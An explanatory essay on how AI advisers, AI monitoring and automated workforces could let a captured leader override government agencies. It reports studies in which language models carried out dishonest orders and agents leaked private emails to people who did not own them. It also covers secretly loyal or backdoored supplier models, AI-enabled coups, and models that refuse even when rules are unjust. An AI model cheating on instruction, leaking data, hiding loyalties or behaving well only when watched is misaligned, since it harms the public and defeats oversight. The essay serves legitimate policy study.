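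Inspection and field knowledge are the hardest parts of an agency's expertise to replace, because someone has to visit the factory, fly the aircraft or persuade a business to answer a survey. AI can help choose which factory to visit, but it can't by itself give a leader thousands of willing inspectors.

Accountability raises C instead of V. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, a leader who followed the FDA's advice can blame the agency, but one who overruled it on an AI system's advice may have to take the blame. The companies that build these systems may not want this responsibility either. Google DeepMind, for example, refers users of its weather model to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

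### How AI could strengthen an agency

Agencies can use AI too, and a more capable agency may earn a better reputation. The National Hurricane Center is the best example. Four days before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in 2025, the center's forecast of the storm's track was off by only 11 nautical miles. Google DeepMind says its model helped the center predict the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall. AI's contribution to the center's record accuracy in the Pacific that year is hard to determine, because the storms there were somewhat easier to predict than usual.

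The model of deference suggests when this would help. In the earlier example, an error-prone agency's mistakes raised the leader's loss from deferring to 1.015, just enough for the leader to overrule it. If AI halved the variance of those mistakes, the loss would fall to about 0.83 and the leader would defer. But if the leader's own AI adviser cut V to 0.4, the leader would overrule even a perfectly accurate agency, because deferring to it would still mean a loss of 0.64.

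An agency in that position would have to rely on C. A hurricane center that gives coastal towns an extra day's warning probably gains supporters who would object if a president interfered with it, whether its staff or software produced the better forecast. To keep those supporters, the center has to remain the organization that people associate with the warning, which will be harder if they can get an equally good forecast directly from Google.

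The benefit also depends on having staff who can check the results. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. An agency that merely passes on an AI system's output can't plausibly claim to know more than a leader who has the same system.

### How far officials rely on AI advice

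Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the government's inventory as of April 13, 2026, and had deployed or piloted about half of them (1,818). They classified 445 as high-impact, meaning the system can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. Veterans Affairs (215), Justice (114) and Homeland Security (55) accounted for 86 percent of these. These figures come from *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The Veterans Affairs systems range from clinical tools to benefits processing, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (Oliverio, 2026).

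These counts measure how widely agencies use AI, but not how often officials follow its advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

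That is some evidence against blind trust in machines, but if officials treat an algorithm like a human expert, it already has considerable influence. The civil servants may also have been unusually cautious, because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. The experiments used simple predictions rather than a conversational system that can answer objections. Heavy workloads may matter more than trust, since an official with hundreds of cases and no time to check them will tend to accept the system's recommendations.

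There is much less evidence about political leaders, whose beliefs determine V in the model. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI services, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. He faced criticism for it, and his office said that he did not share sensitive information. Few other leaders have described their use of AI so openly. An agency can't tell how much AI advice has made a leader feel less need for its experts, and it may find out only when the leader stops deferring to them.

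## Arguments and experiments on replacing or monitoring officials with AI

Even if an agency lost its lead in expertise to an AI adviser, it would still have staff who can refuse orders and allies outside government who would object if a leader overruled it. AI threatens the protection that staff provide more than the protection that allies provide. In the best experiment on the question, AI models carried out dishonest instructions much more often than people did. But those models are now old, and obedient AI matters only where governments have handed decisions over to it, which they have so far done slowly.

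### A president's preferences in every decision

A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom don't know what the president wants. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, thinks AI could remove this limit. He imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it to see whether the president would approve. Presidents now have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential "opinion" on wetland permits or organic food labels. In a reply, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) adds that a model based in the Oval Office could change how presidents keep records.

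Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, explains why replacing officials with AI would be such a large change. A president needs both control over what an agency does and skilled staff to do it. Now, a president who dismisses staff who object gains control but loses skill. If AI could do the dismissed staff's work, the president could have both control and skill.

AI can also monitor the officials who stay. According to Rozenshtein, in early 2025 DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. DOGE later used AI to judge from employees' weekly reports whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same tools could search every work email for signs of dissent, and that the law gives employees little privacy in those emails.

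Such monitoring would probably make many mistakes. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 officials are quietly obstructing the president, and that the software flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 5,850 people, but only 900 of them, or 15 percent, would be obstructing the president. An honest leader would find this a poor basis for dismissals, but a captured leader might not mind the errors, because officials who know that software reads their email will be more careful about objecting, especially if they can be fired at will.

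The weakest part of Rozenshtein's scenario is the assumption that the model would carry out the *president's* wishes. Rozenshtein suggests keeping it accurate by occasionally checking a few decisions with the president. But if someone had slanted 1 percent of 100,000 decisions and the president reviewed a random 50, there would be a 60 percent chance that the president saw none of the slanted ones. An adviser who controlled the model could therefore influence a thousand decisions without persuading the president of anything.

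Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses the history of imperial China to describe how rulers can gradually lose authority to the administrators who stand between them and the state. Niu argues that AI could have a similar effect and make failures less likely to become public even when they are just as common. Weber made a related point about absolute monarchs.

### An AI workforce loyal to a few leaders

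Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and tells it to put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

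The main concern in these arguments is an illegal seizure of power, but a captured leader is already in office and would need much less from an AI workforce. The AI would mainly have to carry out orders that experienced officials would question or delay.

The argument depends on AI being able to do officials' work. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts, and in April 2025 they thought this would take capabilities far beyond those of the time. AI has since caught up with experts at some kinds of prediction, but it still can't inspect a factory by itself. Selective enforcement takes little skill, however, so less capable systems may be enough for it.

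The argument also assumes that governments will deploy AI widely and make it more obedient than the people it replaces. Davidson and colleagues don't think this obedience is automatic. They expect strong pressure for government AI to follow the law and ethical norms. But they worry that leaders will push for loyalty, that scrutiny will weaken in a crisis, and that it's hard to specify what an AI system should do when the law, its instructions and ordinary morality conflict. An AI system may also know less about the context than an official, and so be easier to mislead about whether an order is proper.

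Some current AI agents follow instructions from people other than their owners. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, disclosing 124 email records in response to one, and refused only the obviously suspicious ones. Better engineering may fix this, but until it does, a foreign government might find it easier to instruct an agency's AI directly than to gain control over the president.

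### Whether people and AI carry out dishonest instructions

The best evidence on obedience comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them, with more money for higher numbers. The agents were four language models and another 975 people, who earned more if they followed the instructions. In a second experiment, the agents reported earnings on which the person giving the instructions owed a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross.

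| Agents told to cheat as much as possible | Share that did so |
|---|---|
| People, across the two tasks | about 25 to 40% |
| AI models, tax task | about 60% |
| AI models, die-roll task | about 95% |

In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat, whichever warning it received. The three newer models mostly refused only when the user's own instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was not enough. This is discouraging for agencies, since a leader who wanted to misuse an AI system would be very unlikely to include a specific ban in the order.

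Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the orders. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. About 75 percent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, and about half when they chose the data that trained it. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit," about 15 percent were honest. The last result probably exaggerates the change, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. Still, an official who would never write the rule "audit the president's critics" might agree to adjust a setting that has the same effect.

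These experiments are only a rough guide to government. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and the human agents who refused lost only a bonus. Real officials might obey more often because they could lose their careers, or less often because of professional standards. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

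A newer study of a related question supports the same conclusion. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one AI agent made unsafe requests of another, which was more likely to comply when it had the lower status. An agency's AI would presumably treat a president as having higher status.

### Why varied judgment makes a bureaucracy harder to redirect

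Copies of an AI system tend to make the same decision, which may matter more than the difference in obedience between AI and human officials. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) builds on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that differences in officials' moral outlooks keep a bureaucracy stable. One official overlooks or goes along with a problem that another questions or reports. Schmitz and Bryson warn that replacing these officials with uniform AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies, even lawful ones.

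Suppose an improper order is carried out only if five officials in turn comply. If each has a 40 percent chance of complying, the highest human rate in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, and they decide independently, the order is carried out 1 percent of the time. With five AI systems that each comply 60 percent of the time, also independently, it is carried out 8 percent of the time. But five copies of one model would probably all comply or all refuse, so the order would be carried out close to 60 percent of the time.

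AI could have a similar effect on leaks. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that government AI will not expose scandals by default, because its designers will build it to protect secrets. If 100 officials know about an abuse and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance falls to 18 percent. Real officials influence one another, so these figures overstate how much having more officials raises the chance of a report, but replacing officials with AI would probably still lower it.

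Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe the number of civil servants and their long careers as ballast. A new president has to change the behavior of thousands of people before an order has much effect. They argue that if AI ran a welfare program, one change to its instructions could make the program favor one group over another. An automated agency might be as easy to redirect as Kennedy's vaccine committee, because few people would have to agree.

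Because officials' judgment varies, two people with identical claims may get different answers. This variation also slows honest presidents. Schmitz and Bryson don't oppose AI in government, and they think it could make agencies more transparent. They would require that humans remain accountable for decisions and that staff can verify that the systems work. They would also keep AI out of tasks where it would undermine the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability. These limits would preserve much of agencies' protection from political leaders, but mostly by keeping the officials, so they would save less money than full automation.

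### Compliance systems that a later government inherits

A leader can inherit an obedient AI system from a predecessor instead of building one. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models a government that adopts AI in good faith but may lose power to a successor who wants to escape democratic limits. AI outputs are uncertain and open to challenge, so the first government creates standard tests that decide which actions pass review. These tests make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but because their criteria are stable, the successor can learn them and find abusive policies that pass.

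Peterson writes the chance that such a successor succeeds in breaking down the limits as

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ + ηxs).

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. The exponent covers abuse that stays within the rules. In it, μ is the risk that exists without the AI system, x is how much of the government's work goes through the system, s is how standardized the system's review is, and η is how much the system adds to the risk. More standardization lowers F₀ but increases the exponent.

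The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. It sets μ to 0.05, F₀ to 0.6(1 − s)², and ηx to 0.1 for a government that uses little AI and 0.5 for one that uses a lot.

| Standardization (s) | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Total risk with little AI | Total risk with much AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 14% | 42% |

With little AI, full standardization is much safer than none. With a lot of AI, the risk falls and then rises as standardization increases, because open abuse is already rare and further standardization mainly helps the successor.

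Peterson notes that in a traditional agency, a leader who wanted to use enforcement against opponents would have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons. Some would refuse or talk to the press. An AI system could process the cases and supply the reasons.

Peterson proposes limiting how often political officials can put proposals through the system, keeping the people who review policies separate from those who carry them out, and reversing abuses quickly. These safeguards take longer to establish than the AI because they need laws and independent staff. Later governments may also undo only part of a risky system because services have come to depend on it.

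The model contains no data, so it shows how this could happen, not how likely it is. Clearer standards might also leave fewer ambiguous cases to exploit, and Peterson accepts that this could cancel the effect if the ambiguity shrank fast enough. The danger should be smaller where AI only gives advice. It could arise without a change of government, because a president captured mid-term would already control the system and have staff who know which proposals pass.

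### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most direct reply to these worries is to build AI that can refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that government AI agents should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen," which would break the law whenever doing so helped their superior and they expected to get away with it. The proposal would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress could require agencies to show that their AI agents obey the law before it funds them.

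Designing AI to refuse illegal orders matters more in government than elsewhere because punishment afterwards works poorly there. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state, and prison does not deter an AI agent. AI might eventually refuse more reliably than people do, since it has no salary or pension to lose.

Law-following AI faces serious obstacles. Someone could hide a way to override the restrictions, or the agent could behave well only when observed. Presidents also claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and a Supreme Court that favors presidential control might object if Congress required the president's AI to follow a different interpretation. The idea is still at an early stage. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus.

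Even an AI official that followed the law perfectly would offer only partial protection against a captured leader, because most of that leader's orders would be legal. An AI tax auditor should refuse to choose targets by their politics. But it would presumably obey a lawful instruction to audit an industry whose leading companies supported the opposition, and might do so more faithfully than human auditors who noticed the companies' politics. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough for military AI, because real conflicts also involve unclear cases.

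Existing models may also adhere to rules too strictly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A human official might quietly help a citizen get around such a rule, but an AI system that never did so would benefit a leader who could rewrite the rules.

### How quickly a government could automate an agency

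In April 2025 the White House budget office told every agency to speed up its use of AI and remove barriers to it, according to the Washington Examiner. A year later, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote that advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, and that governments are slow to adopt software. To adopt AI, an agency has to sign contracts, connect the AI to its records and defend the change in court. Lawsuits can delay a change by more than a year, as they did with the layoffs at the consumer bureau.

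Agencies also lack good ways to tell whether an AI agent is ready for use. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents and concluded that the tests do not meet public institutions' needs. That should make a careful agency hesitate to adopt AI agents, but it won't stop a leader who doesn't care whether they work well.

The delay also happens only once. A president who wants to automate an agency today might need years, but a later president who inherits the automated agency could change its instructions in an afternoon. Slow adoption therefore protects an agency better from capture in the next year or two than from capture a decade from now.

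### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies that supply AI can also refuse a leader's demands, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and on March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

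A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August and blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The company acted somewhat like an official who refuses an order, and the leader responded by trying to replace it. The refusal was public, which would be valuable if the leader were captured. But the consequences for the company give other suppliers a strong reason to agree to whatever a government asks. The 180-day deadline suggests that replacing an AI system across a large department can take months, although changing the instructions of one already in use may take minutes. A leader can also avoid a supplier's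 refusal by using a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama.

The government also has a good argument. The appeals court took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. And if a company can decide which lawful orders a department may carry out, unelected people have gained influence over that department.

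A supplier could use that influence without telling anyone. Schneier and Sanders warn that a few companies can alter their models in ways the public can't see, and that political leaders can pressure those companies. Schmitz and Bryson add that an AI system on which a government depends could become a tool for blackmail, or disappear if the company went bankrupt. An agency's legal independence offers little protection here, because it doesn't stop a supplier from changing the software that drafts the agency's decisions.

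Davidson and colleagues call the most serious version a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an agency while working for someone else. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, but they expected this to become easier as AI did more of the work of developing AI, because fewer people would be watching.

They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. How much this helps depends on how an agency uses the systems. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If an agency divides its work among three suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14 percent, though each handles only a third of the work. If all three check every decision and the majority wins, the chance that compromised systems control the outcome falls to 0.7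 percent. These figures hold only if the suppliers' weaknesses are unrelated. Peterson notes that different companies' models often share training data and methods, so a technique that works against one may work against others.

Using the same AI supplier for a leader and an agency is especially risky if the leader's AI adviser is misaligned. The same model might advise the president, draft the agency's decisions and check whether the agency's staff comply. The model could then pursue its own aims directly through the agency, and an official who asked it whether an order seemed suspicious would be consulting the model that had recommended the order.

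### Whether outside groups would defend an automated agency

Automation would remove some of an agency's defenders. An agency with few employees would have no strong union to sue on their behalf, as the consumer bureau's union did, and few people who could resign in protest or speak to reporters.

Other allies' support doesn't depend on an agency's human staff. The pediatricians who sued over the childhood vaccine schedule objected to the advice, and would probably have sued even if software had written it. Companies that need predictable decisions would also have reason to complain if an automated regulator became erratic. But a change in an AI system's instructions is even harder to notice than the gradual loss of experienced reviewers, which provoked little resistance at the FDA. An automated agency might also end up like the old Interior Department, which had many beneficiaries but few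 defenders.

A British survey experiment gives some idea of how the public might react to AI doing officials' work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people descriptions of how officials or AI might handle taxes, welfare claims and bail assessments. Average trust in government was 3.21 after descriptions of human officials and 3.71 after descriptions of AI's benefits, but the AI descriptions also made people feel less in control.

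Some participants also read that the government could become dependent on AI and lose its human skills. Among them, 81.6 percent felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 percent of those who read about human officials, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Two other warnings, that AI decisions might be hard to understand or hard to challenge, had similar effects. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of those who read one of the three warnings wanted the government to use less AI.

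A leader who automates an agency and delivers faster service might therefore gain support at first, which would make it easier to overrule the remaining staff. Opponents would have to persuade people that the dependence was real. The experiment can't show whether they would succeed, because participants answered within minutes of reading a warning and had heard no reply from the government. It also measured trust in government as a whole, whereas Carpenter's theory depends on whether people will act to defend a particular agency, which is much harder to measure in a survey.

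An agency's outside allies could also use AI. If a health secretary published a long technical case for withdrawing a vaccine, a medical association could use AI to check every cited study the same day. Members of Congress and judges could do the same, and would depend less on the executive branch to explain its evidence. In the earlier model, an AI adviser lowers the leader's uncertainty (V), but AI that helps legislators and courts recognize a bad policy could raise the political cost of overruling the agency (C).

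O'Keefe and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to favor the executive unless Congress acts. A president can direct one system toward one purpose, while Congress has 535 voting members who disagree. The executive branch also holds most of the data, and Rozenshtein points out that the president can veto limits on the use of AI. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of AI systems that automatically obey court orders or report to congressional committees, but these ideas are research questions rather than working designs.

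Written instructions may give outsiders the most practical way to check what political leaders tell AI systems to do. A minister can hint to an official in private, but someone has to give an AI system its instructions in a form that a computer can store. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Schmitz and Bryson caution that digital systems don't necessarily keep such records or prevent people from altering them. Congress could require agencies to send copies of the instructions to its own auditors, whom the president can't dismiss.
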